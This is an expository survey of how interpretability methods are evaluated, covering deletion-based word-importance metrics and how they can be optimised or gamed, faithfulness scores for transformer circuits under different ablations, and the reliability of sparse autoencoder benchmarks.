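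Another of their tests involves judging whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Neither longer training nor their changes to the NLA improved the score much after the early steps. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that the activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

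## Scoring word-importance explanations by deleting words

The simplest way to find out whether a hint changed a model's answer is to delete the hint and run the model again. Researchers also delete ordinary words and rerun the model, both to produce word-importance explanations and to score them.

A word-importance method gives each word of an input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, compare five such methods:

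- The gradient method measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the vector that represents a word. Integrated gradients adds up these reactions as the vector grows from zero to its actual value.
- Occlusion deletes one word and records how far the output falls.
- LIME deletes many random groups of words, fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs and uses the formula's coefficients.
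- SHAP averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words.

There is no gold standard for the reasoning inside the model, so researchers check the scores against the model's own behaviour. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, gave the two most common metrics their usual form. Let s be the model's confidence in its original prediction, x the whole text and R the words that the explanation selects:

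    sufficiency        =  s(x) − s(R only)         lower is better
    comprehensiveness  =  s(x) − s(x without R)    higher is better

Both formulas need only a set of words, which some models select directly. For methods that give each word a score, DeYoung and colleagues kept the top-scoring words, as many as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset. They also computed the metrics for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. Both approaches use only the order of the scores.

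Suppose a text has three words, A, B and C. The model's confidence is 0.1, plus 0.6 if A, B or both are present, plus 0.2 if C is present, so the full text gets 0.9.

| Explanation | Confidence with only these words | Confidence without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

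Sufficiency measures whether the selected words are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction needs them. Sufficiency ranks A above C because A alone restores most of the confidence. Comprehensiveness ranks C above A because B makes up for the loss of A. The two metrics also disagree about the best pair.

ERASER also compares explanations with the words that people marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues openly matched the metric for this comparison to the output, using one class of metrics for methods that select words and another for methods that score them. The results can conflict with those of the deletion metrics. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with people better than LIME did (an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020)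 calls this a contradiction in the evaluation, since an explanation can resemble the human gold standard without scoring well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their metrics were the best, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness are still in use, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models.

### Searching for the best score

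The deletion metrics depend only on the model, the text and the explanation. An explanation method already has access to the model and the text, so it can search for the explanation that scores best. Zhou and Shah call this property solvability. Ordinary accuracy lacks it, because a classifier under test has no access to the correct labels.

Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion, which scores each word by how much the model's confidence drops when that word alone is deleted, gets the best possible result on two metrics. The first is the rank correlation between the words' importance scores and these drops, which is 1 for occlusion because its scores are the drops. The second is how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Occlusion ranks the word with the largest drop first, so with two classes, if any single deletion changes the prediction, deleting that word does. With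 three or more classes this can fail, because a smaller drop may be enough if another class gains confidence. They then ask why anyone who accepts these metrics would use a different explainer.

The same question applies to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah average each over every step as words are deleted or added in order of importance, and subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get one score. In the three-word example, it is easy to try every order. Swapping A and B changes nothing, which leaves three cases:

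| Order of importance | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Occlusion scores C at 0.2 and both A and B at zero, because deleting A or B alone has no effect. It therefore returns the worst of the three orders, although it is optimal for the other two metrics.

The average sentence in Zhou and Shah's film-review data has 19 words, which can be ordered in more than 10¹⁷ ways. So they used a beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the 100 best partial orders at each step. The last two columns of the table give the share of words deleted before the prediction changed (lower is better) and the correlation with single deletions, neither of which the search optimised.

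| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Words deleted before change | Correlation with single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.004 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.527 |
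| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.438 |

### Reasons to use another explainer

The reason is not that the search is too slow. Even a search that kept a single partial order beat LIME on the combined score (0.697 against 0.649) and took 0.38 seconds per explanation instead of 4.75.

The search might also exploit quirks of the metric or of the model. On the two extra metrics in the table, the search came first and third, but this is only mildly reassuring because those metrics also work by deleting words. To test for quirks of the model, Zhou and Shah randomly swapped words in each ranking, reasoning that the scores of a ranking that relied on such quirks would drop sharply. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the others' on some metrics but remained competitive.

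The metrics themselves may be flawed. In *This movie is great, superb and beautiful*, deleting any one of the three adjectives may leave the prediction unchanged, so a metric based on single deletions misses the importance of all three. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness reduce this problem by also deleting several words at once. Random explanations scored best on another metric, which checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words are added from least to most important. Zhou and Shah traced this result to a fundamental flaw in the metric.

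The search that does best on a deletion metric is not always the best at finding the words a model relies on. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to reviews and planted words that revealed the label, so a model could succeed only by using those words. When they planted a sentence in one class only, the search recovered 92% of the planted words, more than any other method. When they planted sentences in both classes, it recovered 67%, behind LIME and occlusion at 72%. When they instead replaced common words, such as *a* or *the*, according to the label, SHAP recovered 65% and the search 60%. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting a planted word does not turn the text into an example of the other class, so the search misses the contrast that the model learned.

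They would prefer to measure whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation. They also point out that solvability works in reverse. Anyone can turn an explainer into a metric by scoring explanations on how closely they match its output, and that explainer then gets the best score by definition.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations test whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as an empty text. Methods designed to satisfy this established check pass it trivially. In the three-word example, the scores should total 0.8, and SHAP meets this condition by giving A and B 0.3 each and C 0.2. An explanation that gave the whole 0.8 to C would also pass.

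Some researchers now optimise the metric openly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that optimises the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, and uses the difference between those areas as the main faithfulness score. It also reports other measures, including the smallest change that alters the predicted class and the explanation's sensitivity to unimportant noise.

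### Higher scores for the same explanations

Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and searched for better-scoring explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, kept the explanations and changed the model. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it.)

They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a normal text, the explanation's words alone, or the text without those words. They then put this detector in front of the original model. For a normal text, the combined system returned the original model's prediction. For the explanation alone, it reported full confidence in the predicted class, and for the remaining words it reported none. Here are the results for film reviews, where each explanation consisted of the top 10% of words:

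| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The combined score is again comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It can't exceed 1, because if the model's confidence in the full text is c, deleting words can lower it by at most c, and keeping only the explanation can raise it by at most 1 − c. On another dataset, LIME's score rose from 0.16 to 1.

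The predictions' F1 stayed at 92.4, and the explanations for normal reviews did not change. Random words now scored twice as high as LIME had with the original model. On some other datasets, the detector occasionally misclassified a normal text as a fragment, and F1 fell by up to 1.5 points.

The scores describe the altered system correctly, since deleting the selected words removes its confidence. But a system's behaviour on fragments can be unrelated to its behaviour on the reviews people want explained. The trick requires control of the model, so it doesn't undermine a comparison of explainers on one fixed model. It is a serious problem for a benchmark like ERASER, which also compares different models along with their explanations.

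Hsia and colleagues then tested EVAL-X, a proposed safeguard against explanations that only encode the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X trains a separate model on texts with random words hidden, then uses it to predict the label from the explanation alone. For each review, the researchers took the predicted label and selected the ten words most typical of that label in the training data, without further consulting the model being explained. The separate model still recovered the label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original accuracy of 92.5% for the ten words to pass as a genuine explanation.

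### Fragments unlike the training data

Hsia's detector works because a text with deleted words looks different from a normal one. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this difference distorts scores even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. They imagine a model that has learned the sentiment of single words. To "delete" a word, the evaluator replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that symbol depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, so the measured drop does too.

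They concede that, for one trained model, the deletion undoubtedly caused the drop. But they object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also trained the models on fragments. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but made the models far more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the scores of explanations found by a simple search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points on one dataset, and sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 on another. Hase and colleagues suggest that fragments that push confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the model has not been trained on fragments.

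The change in training affected the size of the scores more than which method won. Hase and colleagues' more refined search had the best sufficiency in every reported comparison, with either kind of training, and the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten. Even the random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten, which supports Zhou and Shah's point that the metric is easy to optimise. The remedy suits people who can train their own model, but anyone who retrains a model already in use would be explaining a different one.

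*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion metrics also depends heavily on what replaces the missing parts of the input, for example noise or generated content.

"Soft" versions of the two metrics are meant to avoid extreme fragments by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this favours methods whose scores are high on average, because those methods keep more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. Gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and got no more than 0.089.

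Huang and Chan rescaled every method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected number of words. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency on both models they tested, but still beat at least two established methods on comprehensiveness. The same paper introduces a new explainer, which came first on the corrected comprehensiveness metric. Huang and Chan acknowledge that its design is "well aligned" with their soft metrics and may be less suited to metrics based on the order of a few top words. This match makes the first place weaker evidence that the explainer is better in general. It is not evidence that they shaped the metric to favour their explainer, because the correction removes a real bias.

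### Three metrics with three different winners

In the three-word example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank A and C in opposite orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. They prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are rank-non-equivalent. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in output that an explanation predicts and the actual drop.

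The proof is a single example with four features, which can be read as four words. The full text scores 20, and deleting words 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two words.

| Importance of words 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
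| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The first explanation is what occlusion would return, so it perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one word, but it comes last on the other two metrics. Word 1 matters a great deal when the other words are present, yet the score is only 1 when words 1 and 2 are the only ones present. Adding a word never lowers the score here, so the example doesn't depend on odd behaviour of that kind.

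The proof shows that the metrics can disagree but not that they often do. In Zhou and Shah's results, average sufficiency and average comprehensiveness rank the seven methods in the same order, except that occlusion and integrated gradients swap places. But agreement on averages helps little when someone needs to explain a single decision. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric is not a neutral technical step and propose a framework for justifying the choice in a particular setting, such as notices to people refused credit.

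### Predicting the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that doesn't rely on deletion. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They apply this to tables of data, where each feature is a column, such as a patient's age:

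1. Compute the explanation on training data and draw a curve for each feature, showing its effect at each value. For SHAP and LIME, this means averaging the importance scores of cases with similar values.
2. For a new case, read off the effect of each feature and add the effects to a constant.
3. Compare the totals with the model's actual outputs, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor no better than the average output.

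Across 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence, which produce curves directly, scored 0.713 and 0.702. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.416, so the score depends on the content of the explanation.

They compared their score with five older metrics, though not with sufficiency or comprehensiveness. The first column below gives the average rank correlation between their score and each older metric when both rank the four methods on the same data and model. The second shows how often each metric scored an intact explanation higher than a deliberately damaged one, where guessing would give 50%.

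| Metric | Correlation with the new score | Intact explanation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.452 | 98.0% |
| Infidelity | 0.433 | 73.8% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.035 | 95.8% |
| Sparseness | 0.012 | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 0.003 | 32.4% |
| The new score | – | 96.7% |

Faithfulness correlation compares the total importance of random groups of features with the drop in output when average values replace them. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the importance is on a few features. Damaging an explanation often increased this concentration, so both metrics usually scored the damaged version better. Infidelity performed well with heavy noise but scored the intact explanation better than the shuffled one only 34.7% of the time.

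The new score was therefore about as good as the best older metric at detecting damage, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim it is better. They also acknowledge the test may favour it, because the score is computed directly from the curves they damaged. Zhou and Shah's question applies here too, since someone who wants the highest score could fit curves straight to the model's outputs and skip the explanation method.

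Selbæk and Hammer restrict the predictor to a sum of separate effects, because a more flexible one could learn things that the explanation doesn't contain. This suits the explanations they test but penalises any model in which features interact. In the three-word example, if each word is independently present half the time, the best such sum is 0.25, plus 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. It predicts 1.05 for the full text instead of 0.9, and its R² is only 0.71. No sum of separate effects can express the statement "A or B, and also C", which describes the model exactly.

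To tell whether a low score comes from a poor explanation or from a model with many interactions, they also report how well the partial dependence curves reproduce the model. They prove that no sum can score higher than these curves when the features are independent. Features in real data are rarely independent, and 48% of the scores for the other three methods were higher.

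## Scoring circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also run deletion tests inside a network. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, often with the connections between them, that researchers say performs a particular task. To check the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure what share of the task score remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Like sufficiency for words, faithfulness measures whether the selected items are enough on their own.

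The most studied circuit handles sentences such as *When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for*, where the next word should be *Mary*. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues published the circuit in 2023. It contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. (Attention heads are the components that move information from one word to another.)

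The score uses logits, the raw numbers a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities:

    faithfulness = (circuit's logit for Mary − circuit's logit for John)
                   / (full model's logit for Mary − full model's logit for John)

Suppose the full model gives *Mary* 16 and *John* 13, a difference of 3. If the circuit alone gives them 15 and 12.4, the difference is 2.6 and faithfulness is 87%. A difference of 3.6 would give 120%, which can happen if the ablated parts normally raise *John* relative to *Mary*. If the circuit scores *John* 0.3 higher than *Mary*, faithfulness is −10%.

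### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. They then rescored the IOI circuit while varying three choices:

- The part to ablate. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another.
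- The replacement value. Mean ablation uses a component's average activation over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on one other prompt. Here the other prompts named three different people, as in *When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for*.
- The word positions. The published circuit specifies where in the sentence each head matters, and an evaluator can respect these positions or ignore them.

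Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on nodes, took positions into account, and got a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring positions also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches the original claim, gave a median score well above 100%.

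Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's faithfulness score. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. On a few prompts, faithfulness reached tens of thousands of per cent, which happens when the full model barely prefers one name and the denominator is therefore close to zero.

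*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the published circuit and for three circuits found by algorithms. Its scale also subtracts the score of a model with everything ablated, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 87%. Optimal ablation replaces activations with learned constants that disturb the model's output as little as possible.

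| IOI circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The published circuit retains 96% or 64% of the score, depending on which value replaces the ablated activations. ACDC's circuit scores higher than the published one under mean or resample ablation and lower under optimal ablation. Running more prompts would not remove these differences, because each ablation method tests the circuit on a different task.

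Miller and colleagues argue that some of the choices have a right answer. For example, if researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges. Wang and colleagues described edges but tested nodes, so their metric fitted their output too loosely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that testing nodes can make a circuit look better than it is, because each chosen component keeps all its outgoing connections, including ones the circuit leaves out. On the IOI circuit, however, the stricter edge test gave the higher percentage.

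### How the ablation helps choose the circuit

Discovery algorithms use ablation to decide what belongs in a circuit. ACDC, for example, ablates each edge in turn by replacing the value it carries, and discards the edge if the output barely changes. A different replacement value can therefore produce a different circuit.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose workings are known exactly, because a compiler built it from a short program. For each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are *x*. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same at a given position in every string. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge appear essential.

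An earlier study used the circuit that zero ablation requires as the gold standard for testing three algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation, and none recovered it fully. After Miller and colleagues changed the gold standard to the circuit that resample ablation requires and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. Neither gold standard is wrong, because whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task. The choice of ablation decides this implicitly.

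For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits those who take this as given and want to find how the model selects the right name.

A search that selects for faithfulness can also pick the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits to see whether the one with higher faithfulness also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. For circuits found by four discovery methods, the one with higher faithfulness agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

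The share also depends on the replacement value. For a task that involves completing a span of years with a later year, they made circuits by randomly swapping parts of a known one. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of these circuits with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. They explain that the parts left in the circuit receive altered inputs, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates those inputs. To support this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, which corrected the ranking in 96.

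The experiment itself favors faithfulness under resample ablation over faithfulness under zero ablation, because Geng and colleagues also used resample ablation to measure agreement with the full model. The 13.2% to 24.4% result is more informative, because both of its measurements used resampling and still disagreed.

### What MIB standardised

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for this kind of research, fixed many of these choices. They provide four tasks (IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions) and pair every prompt with set counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations. Their formula compares the circuit with an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

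    faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and 2.4 for the circuit. The empty circuit runs entirely on activations from the counterfactual prompt, so its m might be −3. Faithfulness is then 5.4/6, or 90%, whereas the older formula gives 80%.

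Mueller and colleagues also observed that researchers had used "faithfulness" both to find the parts that help with a task and to find every part that affects it, so they split it into two scores. Both scores use a curve that plots faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits scored 1.2 at every size would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. If they all scored 0.8, CPR would fall to 0.8 but CMD would still be 0.2.

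Scoring circuits at many sizes avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the area under the curve gives little weight to small circuits. The area is measured over the proportion of edges, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of its width, while those with more than half account for 50%. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand needs the individual points on the curve.

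The benchmark still favours methods that use the same kind of ablation as it does. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP, a fast discovery method, had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this fit between metric and method, calling the advantage "expected" because the counterfactual version searches under nearly the same conditions as the test.

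Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for IOI, so they could check the edges directly. They scored methods on this model by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. The counterfactual version of EAP scored 0.73, the mean version 0.78 and the optimal version 0.77, so the counterfactual version's large advantage on CMD disappeared. Another method, which measures the effect of each edge exactly, had the best CMD on GPT-2 (0.02) but an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. One purpose-built model is weak evidence about GPT-2, but these results are a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method found the right edges.

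Standardising the counterfactuals makes scores comparable but doesn't settle which counterfactual is right. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, leaves the choice open and reports results for several ablation methods. Researchers have begun to compete on the standard score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) ranked circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, and methods that combined several rankings or filtered out parts with unstable effects did particularly well.

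### What a faithful circuit can miss

A circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that neither CPR nor CMD measures how much the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. The paper adds a second curve that measures the damage from ablating the circuit, much as comprehensiveness complements sufficiency for words. It also caps both curves at 1, so outperforming the model doesn't raise a circuit's score. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a related problem called strong circuit non-uniqueness, in which two circuits with little overlap both preserve nearly all of a model's performance. When this happens, faithfulness can't identify either circuit as the mechanism.

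Averages also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. With mean ablation, the published IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2's errors. On the rest, it gave the right name where GPT-2 had given the wrong one. Errors barely affect the average because they are so rare. One test set of 26,000 prompts had only 225.

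The model might have only narrowly preferred its wrong answers, so that any small disturbance would flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by an equally narrow margin. The gap shrank for several MIB tasks but remained for all the IOI circuits. They then restored some of the omitted attention heads at particular word positions, making 63 additions in all. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The published circuit had therefore left out components that help determine what GPT-2 does. As with long-distance links in parsing, this weakness comes from averaging and would affect any kind of circuit.

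### Sparse autoencoders have no gold standard

A circuit made of attention heads can be hard to interpret, because one head may do several jobs. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for simpler units. An SAE rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In the basic design, training minimises

    loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the latents' activations

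where λ sets how strongly the second term pushes latents towards zero. As with neurons, there is no gold standard, since a language model's true features are unknown. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of SAE evaluations, note that most work on improving SAEs has instead measured how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. That amounts to scoring SAEs on their own training goal.

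Training an SAE to reconstruct activations with few active latents can favor worse latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and one for pigs, so a text about a pig activates both. If the mammal latent changes to "mammals except pigs" and the pig latent also represents what pigs share with other mammals, the SAE can reconstruct the same activations with one active latent instead of two. The score improves, but the SAE no longer has a latent for all mammals. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction with few latents "necessary but not sufficient". In their tests, the Matryoshka design reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but did better on most measures of whether latents match separate concepts.

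Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these measures. Chanin is also one of SAEBench's authors.

| Measure | How evaluators compute it |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | They pick the few latents most related to a concept, such as French text, and train a probe on those latents alone. The score is its accuracy over 5 datasets. |
| sae-probes | They do the same with 113 datasets and a more careful method of training the probe. |
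| Automated interpretation | One language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. |
| RAVEL | They alter latents to change one fact and check that others survive, for example that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | They train a probe for profession on data where profession and gender always coincide, then set the latents most related to gender to zero. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that returns. |
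| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | They set the latents most important to one profession's probe to zero. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss for three other professions. |

### Noise, training and similar SAEs

Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows the smallest score difference between two SAEs, each measured once, that is unlikely to be due to chance.

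| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. This is due to random noise, which averaging over more runs reduces.

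TPP and SCR scores can also fall as an SAE trains, and averaging can't remove this problem. Chanin trained four SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and scored them repeatedly during training. TPP rose during training when evaluators zeroed the standard 10 latents, but fell for all four SAEs when they zeroed 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of 10.

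Chanin regards a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad metric, since it implies that less training makes a better SAE. That is probably right here, but a decline alone doesn't prove it. Training rewards reconstruction with few latents, and the pig example shows how this can damage the separation of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues had found that SCR got worse for most designs as the number of latents grew, and suspected that concepts were splitting across latents. Distinguishing a bad metric from a deteriorating SAE requires knowing the true features.

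Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and split the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between training runs and fluctuation during training. Only seven of 34 metrics (counting each setting separately) differed between variants by clearly more than chance would produce. Four of these come with the basic reconstruction tests, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes. For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at 10 latents, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. Three winners picked at random from four variants would all differ 38% of the time, so these nine metrics behaved roughly as they would if they detected no difference between the variants.

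Agreement between metrics also fell, from an average rank correlation of 0.44 on the four dissimilar SAEs to 0.08 on the similar variants. On the similar variants, sparse probing with one latent tended to reverse the ranking it gave with ten. Rank correlations over four SAEs are coarse, but a developer choosing between similar designs could hardly rely on any one of these rankings. Most of this failure is due to noise, since the variation between training runs and checkpoints is larger than a small real difference between designs.

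### Testing the measures on known features

To test whether the measures track quality, Chanin used synthetic activations, each the sum of a few of 16,384 known feature directions. Some features form hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and measured how closely their latents' directions matched the true ones.

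Sparse probing did fairly well. At the standard setting of 16 latents, its rank correlation with the true match was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The lower figure partly reflects a ceiling, because nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features although the true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP and SCR depended heavily on how many latents the evaluator zeroed:

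| Latents zeroed | TPP's correlation with the true match | SCR's correlation with the true match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

At the standard setting, TPP had no relation to quality. SCR appears to do better there, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. These are failures of validity, so a bad metric is the more likely explanation for SCR's decline during training. SAE training doesn't optimise SCR or TPP, so these are not cases of a metric fitted to a method. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

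This test could not be applied to automated interpretation or RAVEL, because the synthetic data contains no words to describe and there is no language model whose answers RAVEL could change. Both metrics did well on repeated runs and rose during training, but a metric can do that while measuring the wrong thing.

The synthetic gold standard is fitted to the method, since it consists of sparse sums of directions, which is what an SAE outputs. It fairly tests whether a metric identifies a good SAE when the assumption behind SAEs is true. If language models store some concepts in another form, the test can't show how the metrics score an SAE that misses those concepts.

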